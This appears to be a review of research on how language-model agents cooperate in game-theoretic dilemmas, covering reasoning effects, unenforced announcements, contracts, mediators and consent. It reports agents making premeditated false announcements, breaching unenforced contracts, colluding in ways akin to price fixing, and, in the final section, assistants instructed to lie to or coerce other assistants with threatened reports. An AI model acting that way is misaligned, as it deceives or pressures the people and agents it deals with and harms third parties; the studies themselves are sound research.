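*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed similarly to one another in games of competition and coordination, but in the ten games that measured cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

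Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. This decline may be specific to OpenAI's small models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's "Flash" models, cooperation rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3. An agent may therefore treat its partners quite differently after its model is replaced with a successor.

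Affonso also measured how models responded to their partner's previous move and how they played the final round of a game they knew would last ten rounds.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates after the partner cooperated** | 93% | 78% | 2% |
| **Cooperates after the partner defected** | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| **Cooperates in the final round** | 57% | 0% | below 3% |

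Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, because they often cooperate when nobody can punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro appears to cooperate for strategic reasons, since its cooperation rate fell from above 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth.

Claude's result is harder to interpret because nine of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed programs, once in each combination. Suppose tit-for-tat plays ten rounds with a program that always cooperates and ten with one that always defects. It cooperates in 11 of the 20 rounds, or 55%, and in one of the two final rounds, or 50%, although it never defects first. Claude's 57% could likewise mean that it still cooperated with nearly all the programs that had cooperated with it, but this doesn't explain Gemini's fall to zero.

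The other 16 models, including Anthropic's small Haiku models, also played one another. The Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for Anthropic's larger models, though some of that gap may come from the opponents they faced. The trends within OpenAI's Mini models and Google's Flash models are more reliable because those models all played under the same design.

### Does reasoning reduce cooperation?

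Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, give less to others. They first tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in a game where four players can each keep some money or contribute it to a pot that is doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and in 33% when it had to work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced contributions sharply.

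They then compared models from four companies with their reasoning versions or counterparts. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

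Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but by varying amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude nearly always cooperated even with reasoning. Defecting is the dominant choice in a single round, so a model that defects after reasoning may simply have worked out the game correctly.

Repeated play provides stronger evidence that this reasoning can lower a group's earnings. Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 and had them play the contribution game for ten rounds. They told the agents that future interactions were uncertain but not that the game would repeat. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but the group's total earnings fell as the number of o1 agents rose. The two models also influenced each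 other, with GPT-4o contributing less over time and o1 contributing more. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate fell from about 58% to below 50%.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models that reasoned more cooperated less. Its agents played a public goods game in which they could choose to join an institution that punishes free riders at a cost.

The cooperation of models without reasoning may have little to do with the incentives, so it does not show that they are better partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating is always the player's own best choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all used as reasoning models, cooperated every time. The models without reasoning often did not, which suggests that they had not fully understood the payoffs. In the main experiment, the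 reasoning models also responded more strongly to their partner's strategy.

Other results suggest the same thing. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), two Llama models that answered without reasoning cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma, however much of the game's history they were shown. In another dilemma, one of them cooperated 1% of the time when it was shown two past rounds, 99% when it was shown three and never when it was shown five. It is hard to think of a strategy that would explain these changes.

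People cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 29% when partners changed. Most of the language models tested cooperated more than people did and did not show this drop. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and a Phi model cooperated more often with changing partners.

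Affonso's results seem to contradict those of Li and Shirado. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time with or without its reasoning mode, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27% of the time with it and 29% without. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time, whereas Li and Shirado had found that it cooperated in 96 of 100 games.

One possible explanation is that each model in Affonso's study wrote text while deciding, even when its reasoning mode was off. If writing out an argument has the same effect as the steps that Li and Shirado gave GPT-4o, all of Affonso's models were reasoning to some extent. This might also explain the conflicting results for Llama 3.3 70B. When Pal and colleagues restricted it to single-letter answers, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's study, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner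 had defected. But Affonso's figures combine ten games, so the choice of games could also explain the difference.

Because of such conflicts, a cooperation rate from one study is a poor baseline for a consent rule tested in another. A fair comparison needs the same models, games and prompts with and without the rule, as in the study by Tewolde and colleagues.

### Larger groups

Defectors are harder to punish in a large group than in a pair. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Each model wrote a strategy in words and then translated it into code, which played the games in the model's place. The models were asked for some strategies that served the agent itself and others that served the group.

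One of their three games is a contribution game like Li and Shirado's, in which each player has 1 point to keep or give. A contributor gets 2/n points back in a group of n players, so it loses 0.5 points in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Players see only how many others contributed in the last round, so they cannot punish a specific free rider.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. The strategies were programs written with little reasoning by fairly small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini). Still, selfish strategies could take over even if no model were selfish by default, as long as some users asked for them and others saw that they got higher payoffs.

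### Promises that nobody enforces

Agents that can talk might avoid some of these losses by announcing what they will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues tested this with groups of five agents over ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote private plans and then made public announcements one after another, so later speakers knew what earlier ones had announced. They then chose their actions without seeing each other's choices. Afterwards, each agent learned what the others had done and rated its trust in each of them from 1 to 5. These ratings were included in its next planning prompt.

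The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Eighteen conditions used five copies of one model, and another 108 mixed two models. The researchers ran each condition 20 times, and the agents made about 126,000 announcements in total. The table describes the games and shows how often agents in single-model groups did something other than what they had announced.

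| Game | Rules | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | Order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| **El Farol Bar** | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying at home pays 0 | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | Catch 0 to 5 fish; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
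| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | Volunteers get 0; others get 1 if somebody volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| **Public Goods** | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens to a pot that grows by half and is shared equally | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| **Weakest Link** | Choose an effort from 0 to 5; earn 3 times the group's lowest effort minus 2 times your own | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The rates run from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama, although Shi and colleagues write that a single model covers this whole range. Their broader point holds, since each model's rate varied by at least 60 percentage points between games. Claude had a perfect record in Weakest Link because, if everyone else chooses an effort of 5, an agent does best by choosing 5 too and gains nothing by misleading the others about its effort.

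In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agents had nearly always planned to break them. The premeditation rate, the share of broken announcements that also differed from the private plan, was above 99% for GPT and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma and for Llama in El Farol. It was above 90% for Claude in the Diner's Dilemma and for all three models in Public Goods, but much lower in some other conditions. For example, GPT broke 74% of its announcements in the Tragedy of the Commons but had planned to break only about half of those.

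In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT's premeditation rate was only 4.5%. An agent that honestly intends to volunteer has a reason to change its mind when it sees that another agent has promised to volunteer. If all the would-be volunteers reason this way, nobody volunteers and everyone loses 5 points. GPT agents averaged −0.73 points, less than the 0 they would have earned by always volunteering.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, found less evidence of planning. It tested nine models in single-round games, and they broke promises in about 57% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the experimenters in this study assigned the models' announcements. In the repeated games, the wording of the planning prompt may also have encouraged agents to write down deceptive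 plans.

### Honesty without cooperation

The rate of broken announcements changed over the ten rounds in four ways:

- It stayed high for GPT in the Diner's Dilemma, and for Llama in El Farol and Public Goods.
- It dropped quickly for Claude in the Diner's Dilemma, from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, and then stayed between 12% and 28%. In Public Goods, GPT went from 97% to 5% and Claude from 100% to 8%.
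- It declined gradually for Claude in the Tragedy of the Commons, from 95% to 41%, and for Llama in Weakest Link, from 72% to 10%.
- It rose for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10% to a peak of 38%.

Some agents became more honest without becoming more cooperative. In Public Goods, each agent earns 5 points if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes all their tokens. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 over the ten rounds, so its agents were contributing more as well as keeping their word. GPT's agents had learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute almost nothing, and their average payoff ended at 5.03.

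Agents do the opposite in the Diner's Dilemma, where they cooperate but hardly ever tell the truth. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, and the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But whatever the others order, a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more points of value and pays only a fifth of the extra 6 points, for a net gain of 3.8. Everyone ordering the expensive dish is therefore the only equilibrium.

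GPT and Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements in this game. GPT agents mostly announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they earned exactly the equilibrium payoff of 2 points. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and they earned an average of 2.99 points, close to the maximum the group could share. Llama agents' false announcements took nothing from anyone, so a high rate of broken promises does not by itself show exploitation.

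The agents' trust ratings followed the announcements instead of the payoffs. Llama agents rated each other only 1.07 out of 5 on average, although nearly all of them cooperated in every round. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, they all ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned 2 points each. By the fourth round they were honestly announcing that they would order it, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.

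### When different models meet

Llama's habit of ordering the cheap dish put it at a disadvantage in mixed groups. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, even though it had already heard everyone else's promises.

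In Shi and colleagues' view, this happens because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own choice to it, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk.

Their data only partly support this. In groups of five Llama agents, everyone announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, whereas agents that followed announcements would have ordered the expensive one. When Llama announced first in a group with four Claude agents, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time. Llama may tend to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce. Running the same groups without announcements would help distinguish the two explanations.

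Llama agents sometimes outscored their partners. Shi and colleagues report that when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 points each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. This is another reason to doubt that how one model reads announcements explains the results in every group.

The conference abstract for the study by Shi and colleagues mentions payoff gaps of up to 5 points, but the detailed results include a gap of 8.51 in El Farol. In that game, a single Claude agent earned 8.55 points per round by going to a nearly empty bar, while four Llama agents earned close to 0. This does not show that Claude exploited the Llama agents, because they were no worse off than they would have been without it. In all-Llama groups, they almost always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, which also earned them about 0.

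## Do signed contracts and delegation make language-model agents cooperate?

Language models that nearly always defect in a single-round social dilemma cooperate much more when they can sign contracts or delegate to a mediator. The main evidence comes from Tewolde and colleagues, who gave the same models the same games with and without these arrangements. The average score, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), was 0.072 with neither arrangement, 0.695 with mediators and 0.801 with contracts. Software carried out what the agents had agreed to under both arrangements, but in another experiment, agents often broke contracts that were not enforced.

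### How agents draft and sign a contract

The six models in *CoopEval* were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning before answering. *CoopEval* prompted each model to maximise its own points. The four social dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the trust game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it to a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.

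Every combination of models played each game three times, except in the reputation experiments, where partners changed every round. The whole study produced more than 50,000 decisions. With contracts, a game has five steps:

1. Each agent drafts a contract by attaching a whole number to every action. If the number is positive, a player who takes that action receives that many points from the others. If it is negative, the player pays them.
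2. The agents see all the drafts and approve as many as they like.
3. The draft with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
4. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning draft, which takes effect only if all of them sign.
5. The agents choose their actions. Each gives a percentage for every action, and the software draws one accordingly.

A draft for a mediator lists the action the mediator will take for each possible number of delegating players. There is no signing step, and delegating becomes an extra action in the final step. An agent can therefore use the winning mediator even if another agent ignores it.

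One of the published sample prompts has agents vote on two contracts. The actions have the neutral names A0 and A1, and A0 means cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma prompt.

| | A player who chooses A0 | A player who chooses A1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's draft** | pays 6 | receives 11 |
| **Player 2's draft** | receives 5 | pays 8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2's draft would leave a lone defector with −10 points instead of 3, because the defector would transfer 8 points to the other player for its own defection and 5 for the other player's cooperation. Player 1's draft would leave a lone defector with 20 points and the cooperator with −17. Under either draft, the transfers cancel out if both players take the same action.

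With two players, only the gap between the numbers matters. If c(a) is the number that the contract attaches to action a, player i's payoff becomes

u_i(a_i, a_j) + c(a_i) − c(a_j),

and player i controls only the first of the two payments. The threshold of 1 point for the prisoner's dilemma, derived earlier, therefore applies to c(cooperate) − c(defect). The gap is 13 in player 2's draft and −17 in player 1's.

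Other games need a different gap, and the table lists the smallest whole-number gap that works in each, calculated from the payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma, the gap is the bonus for choosing 5 instead of any lower number.

| Game | Makes full cooperation a Nash equilibrium | Makes cooperating weakly dominant |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 1 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 2 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 1 | 3 |
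| **Trust game** | 10 | 10 |

These thresholds help explain which drafts succeeded. In the public goods game, where the smallest possible gap is enough, 94% of the drafts made cooperating weakly dominant. The share was lower in the prisoner's dilemma, at 81%, because Qwen's contracts made cooperation only a Nash equilibrium. With these payoffs, that happens only if the gap is exactly 1, which offsets the temptation to defect but leaves a player indifferent. Claude's contracts for the traveler's dilemma also usually achieved only a Nash equilibrium, which is what a bonus of 1 or 2 points would produce.

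The trust game was the hardest. Claude's drafts succeeded 83% of the time, and the other models' drafts succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time. The player who shares the returns gives up 10 points, so a payment that would be generous in the other games has no effect here.

### Results by game

Tewolde and colleagues report payoffs for each game separately, and the table shows them converted to the same scale as the averages. "Short records" means that agents changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent games. With "long records", they also saw the games of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.

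| | No arrangement | Long records | Short records | Repetition | Mediators | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **Public goods** | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| **Trust game** | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.072 | 0.227 | 0.321 | 0.587 | 0.695 | 0.801 |

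Almost all of the difference between contracts and mediators comes from the public goods game, and in the other three games they are within 0.05 of each other. Repetition did better than either in the trust game, although it needs no agreement. The overall ranking therefore depends on the choice of games, and a set with more trust games and fewer public goods games could have put repetition first.

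Without any arrangement, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Gemini without reasoning and Qwen, which is not a reasoning model, defected as consistently as the reasoning models. This differs from Li and Shirado's results, in which most models without reasoning cooperated.

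When contracts, mediators or repetition led the agents to cooperate, they mostly did so out of self-interest. In their reasoning, they most often gave maximising their own payoff and finding an equilibrium as justifications, as the instructions asked. The cooperation therefore did not depend on the models caring about each other.

### Why some models do better with contracts

The next table gives each model's average score across the four games, against all combinations of partners.

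| | Repetition | Mediators | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning** | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning** | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Players usually agreed on a proposal. In most games, at least one draft received every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. When a contract won the vote, all players signed it at an even higher rate.

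However, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice, but it still spread its percentages over several actions to "stay unpredictable". Being unpredictable helps in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent gains by guessing a player's move, but here it only reduced GPT-4o's own payoff.

Such mistakes do more damage in larger groups. If each agent delegates 80% of the time, both members of a pair delegate in 64% of games, but all three members of a trio do so in only 51%. When any agent fails to delegate, a mediator with a cautious plan defects for those who did. This may be one reason mediators did so much worse in the public goods game, the only one with three players.

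The quality of the proposed mediators also mattered. In the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, 80% to 89% of them made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both, Qwen's often failed in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

A three-player mediator can fail by being too cooperative when one player does not delegate, as in the experiments by Ivanov and colleagues. A mediator in one of the sample prompts has a similar fault, because it plays A0 even when only one player delegates.

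In Ng and Shen's simulated market, a mediator can instead cancel a trade when only one party delegates. They warn agents in the prompt that this prevents exploitation "but may discourage use". The games in *CoopEval* have no such option, so a player who delegates alone still has to play.

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that arrangements may work better when agents can easily see how their choices have changed. A contract states the new payments outright, so after signing a good one, an agent only has to notice that cooperating now earns more.

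### The cost of being too generous

Claude did much worse with contracts than with mediators, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to Claude being "overly nice" to partners that occasionally defected. The difference was largest in the public goods game. Under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points in that game, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everyone does.

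The group averaged 1.44 points, close to the maximum, despite Claude's loss. Claude's figure is very uncertain (the reported margin is ±0.62 points), so a few extreme contracts may account for much of the loss.

### What happens when users switch models

The averages so far assume that all six models are equally common. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to more successful models, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 without any arrangement, but rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediators and 0.999 with contracts.

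GPT-4o lost users both with no arrangement and with mediators. With no arrangement, it earned less than the other models because it sometimes cooperated with defectors. With mediators, it earned less because it often failed to delegate and missed the gains from cooperation. As GPT-4o became rarer, the remaining models met more partners that delegated, so cooperating earned them even more.

In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end. It probably fell in the ranking because the models it had profited from became rare.

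The scores close to 1 belong to the models that are still common at the end. Against that final population, GPT-4o would score only 0.25 with mediators and 0.37 with contracts. The six competing models are also general-purpose, and none was built to exploit the others. The simulation shows that cooperation can survive competition among them, but a specialised exploiter might change the outcome.

### Repetition and reputation

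The theorem described earlier covers repetition and reputation as well as contracts. The version with short records is slightly weaker, because it supports cooperation in a Nash equilibrium but not necessarily a subgame perfect one. Tewolde and colleagues show that seeing the last three rounds, as the agents did, is enough to sustain cooperation in all four games at δ = 0.8.

When the games were repeated, the main difficulty was starting to cooperate. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. A partner that responds in kind will then defect too, and the pair has to re-establish cooperation.

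Reputation also failed. Surprisingly, agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, so they had no reason to build a good record. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the agents' reasoning, far more than under any other arrangement.

Agents given long records scored lower than those given short ones, although long records should in theory be more useful because they let an agent distinguish a partner that defected without provocation from one that was punishing a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also tended to work better when agents remembered fewer rounds and when another round was less likely. The second result is odd, because a lower chance of another round should make a good reputation less valuable. Both factors had little effect on how well repetition worked.

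The ranking changes again in the stag hunt, a game added as a check, where two players do best if both take a risky action and neither then gains by switching to the safe one. Out of a maximum of 5 points, agents averaged 3.67 without any arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators and 4.96 with short records. Contracts helped GPT-4o only slightly and did not help Qwen. Negotiating payments seems to be an unnecessary complication for weaker models when players only need to trust each other.

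### Contracts in longer games

All the contracts in *CoopEval* apply to a single round. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of contracts in longer games, using GPT-4 agents. Four agents moved around a grid and collected apples, which grew back faster when other apples were nearby. Each agent gained by picking an apple immediately, but the group lost future apples if agents stripped an area bare.

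In each round, one randomly chosen agent could propose a contract under which anyone who picked an apple in a sparse area had to pay the others. Code carried out the payments. Over five runs of up to 20 rounds, contracts raised the average reward by 33%, from 2.58 to 3.43, and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13.

Agents did not always understand what they had signed. GPT-4 agents sometimes proposed or accepted a ban on picking nearby apples, then picked them anyway and were penalized. Performance fell when Yan and colleagues let agents choose their contract partners and the length of the agreement. The paper describes unanimous consent, but its sample prompt for another game requires only a majority, so it is unclear how much consent the contracts required.

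A more recent experiment shows how the form of a contract matters. Wyse and colleagues had two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, where an agent had to give up a chip of the same colour to enter a square. One agent started with red chips and the other with blue, and each also had two green chips for the start and goal. An agent earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it had left.

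The agents could promise to pay for each other's moves and then break those promises. Without contracts, they failed to pay 32% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. In the contract version, they first negotiated which squares each would pay for. In one form of contract, the software turned the deal into code and transferred the chips automatically. An agent that had run out of the promised chips lost all its points.

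These coded contracts raised the agents' joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The results were more mixed on boards where each agent needed two chips from the other:

| | Both agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| **No contract** | 61% |
| **Contract in code** | 79% |
| **Contract in ordinary language** | 46% |

For contracts in ordinary language, another language model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the deal covered it. These deals were about as good as the coded ones. Both kinds covered an average of 1.3 squares per agent, so the agents still had to trade for the rest. But agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades, often explaining that their contract made trading unnecessary. An incomplete contract can therefore leave agents worse off than having no contract if they treat it as complete.

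On boards where one agent could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker agent's reward by 68%, while the stronger agent had no significant gain. A self-interested agent in the stronger position had little reason to sign, yet the models accepted 86% of contracts across all boards. Most of these results come from a single run per board, with each model playing against a copy of itself.

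### When nothing enforces the contract

Players in a repeated game can punish a defector themselves, so they don't need outside enforcement. A contract needs someone to collect the payments, and a mediator needs the power to act for the players. In the experiments with binding contracts, the software enforced the terms perfectly and at no cost.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, removed this assumption. In their simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several weeks while prices change and some goods spoil or get lost. Nothing stops either party from breaking the contract.

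The agents broke the contract in 16% to 90% of runs with partners that kept their side of the deal, and they usually gained by doing so. Bad luck with supplies doesn't explain the breaches, because they continued when the contracts became easier to keep.

When the researchers told agents not to break the contract, or described institutional incentives to keep it, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less. Instructions are a weaker safeguard than enforcement because a user who wants higher profits can leave them out of the prompt.

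The agents also had trouble writing good contracts when the future was uncertain. In one highly unpredictable environment, only 3 of 9 pairings of models negotiated a contract that benefited both sides. The agents rarely added clauses for unexpected events unless the prompt suggested it. Agents in *CoopEval* did not have this problem because every possible outcome of the game was known in advance, and a complete contract needed only one number per action.

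### When a mediator only gives advice

Another large study, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), appears to confirm that mediators work. It contains 1,535 scenarios in which two parties make a high-stakes decision, such as whether rival states should limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario is structured as a simple game. In tests on six models, both parties chose the actions with the best total outcome 62% of the time. Adding a mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, to about 93%, while adding contracts raised it by only 3.

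However, these mediators and contracts are sentences added to the prompt, and they work differently from those in *CoopEval*. The prompt says that a respected independent mediator has privately recommended a particular action, but the mediator does not act for anyone. The recommended action is always part of the outcome the researchers consider best. Tewolde and colleagues list such recommendations among the arrangements that leave defection dominant in a social dilemma. The improvement therefore probably comes from models' tendency to follow advice from a trusted source. Repeating the test with a mediator that recommends a harmful action would show whether models follow that advice too.

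A model learns from the contract that the other party has legally committed itself to the cooperative action, but the contract does not bind the model. This leaves the incentive to defect unchanged in a prisoner's dilemma and creates a new one in Chicken, where a driver who is sure that the other will swerve does best by going straight.

Both drivers received this message about each other, and crashes rose from 6% to 38% of games. Non-binding messages also raised crashes, to 26% of games. If the contracts had bound both drivers to swerve, no crash could have happened. Cobben and colleagues therefore provide little evidence against enforceable contracts, but they show the danger of telling agents about commitments nobody enforces.

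### Cooperation at whose expense?

Tewolde cautions that *CoopEval* compared only specific versions of each arrangement. Contracts and mediators may have succeeded partly because the vote gave the agents a single proposal to focus on. Reputation might have done better if the agents had been able to agree on what counts as good behaviour, instead of each interpreting the records by itself.

Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the game. In the traveler's dilemma, as Tewolde and colleagues describe it, two sellers each choose a price. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, though their combined profit is highest when both charge the top price of 5. A contract that rewards choosing 5 raises the cooperation score, but to buyers it is price fixing. Tewolde and colleagues advise caution in using their results because agents may cooperate with each other while disregarding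 everyone else.

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each arrangement, similar to the model cards in which AI companies describe a model's purpose, tests and limitations. The card would list what the arrangement needs to work, what theory guarantees, which version researchers tested, how well it performed and what safety failures they observed. A card for the contracts in *CoopEval* would have to mention that software collects every payment, that in one game one model earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, and that the same contracts could help sellers keep prices high.

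## Can agents manipulate consent or use it to collude?

A consent rule protects a player only if that player understands what it is agreeing to and can refuse without being punished. The rule offers no protection to players whose consent it doesn't require. Agents can also misuse the right to refuse by blocking agreements that everyone else wants.

### When is consent defective?

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of influence by how each changes the other agent's decision:

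- **Persuasion** supplies information, arguments or framings that make the requested action the one the target prefers.
- **Deception** gives the target false beliefs, so it acts on incorrect information.
- **Coercion** threatens or imposes costs, so the target complies to avoid them.

In the signing game, an asker could present a request as ordinary when signing it would lose the signer 6 points. If the asker could take away 7 points after a refusal, it could tell the truth about the request and still get the signature, because the signer would lose more by refusing. An honest persuader would have to point to a real benefit that the signer had overlooked.

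Deception and coercion both make consent defective. A deceived signer doesn't know what it is agreeing to, and a coerced one agrees only to escape a penalty the asker created. Honest persuasion leaves consent intact, but Smith and colleagues' persuasion category also includes social pressure, so some of it would count as manipulation.

Smith and colleagues point out that even an AI agent that cannot suffer could be coerced, because it depends on things another agent can threaten, such as its access to tools, its performance record and the completion of its task.

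### Two assistants arrange a meeting

One of their experiments shows how the three kinds of influence work between equals. Two AI assistants arrange a one-hour meeting for two team leads, and each sees only its own team lead's calendar. Of the eight slots in a calendar, one is preferred, one to four are acceptable, and the rest are bad because they clash with other meetings. In one example, one team lead prefers 11:00 and the other prefers 13:00. Each preferred slot is bad for the other team lead, and only 9:00 is acceptable to both. All 50 pairs of calendars allow a compromise of this kind.

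The software books the meeting only when both assistants select the same slot, so neither can impose a time. The influencer scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable one or no meeting. Six models played the influencer and three played the target.

| Influencer's instructions | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No meeting | Influencer's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
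| **Negotiate honestly** | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.511 |
| **Persuade** | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| **Deceive** | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| **Coerce** | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Deception raised the influencer's score by about 0.28. The persuaders and coercers also got their preferred slot far more often than honest negotiators did, but they lost most of the gain because so many negotiations failed. In all 2,062 failed negotiations, the influencer held out for its preferred slot to the end.

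The instructions to persuade and to deceive both told the agent to get its preferred slot and hold out for it. They differed mainly in that the first banned fabrication, while the second allowed the agent to lie. Permission to lie therefore seems to explain most of the difference in results. One likely reason is that a deceived assistant stops looking for a compromise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered one in 94% of negotiations with a persuader, but in only 36% of those with a deceiver.

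Deception also reduced what the two sides achieved together. If the target's results are scored on the same scale, the target gets about 0.49 against an honest negotiator and at most about 0.08 against a deceiver. The combined score falls from 1.00 to 0.87, so the target loses more than the deceiver gains.

The coercers could file a critical review of the other team lead or a misconduct report against the other assistant. Their results are not fully comparable, because their instructions forbade any concession and the researchers mistakenly stopped these negotiations after 8 messages instead of 12. Every failed negotiation in this group ended at that limit, so coercion might have looked more effective with the full 12 messages. Results also varied widely by target, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving coercers their preferred slot in 13% of negotiations, GPT-5.4 Mini in 73% and Gemma 4 in 79%.

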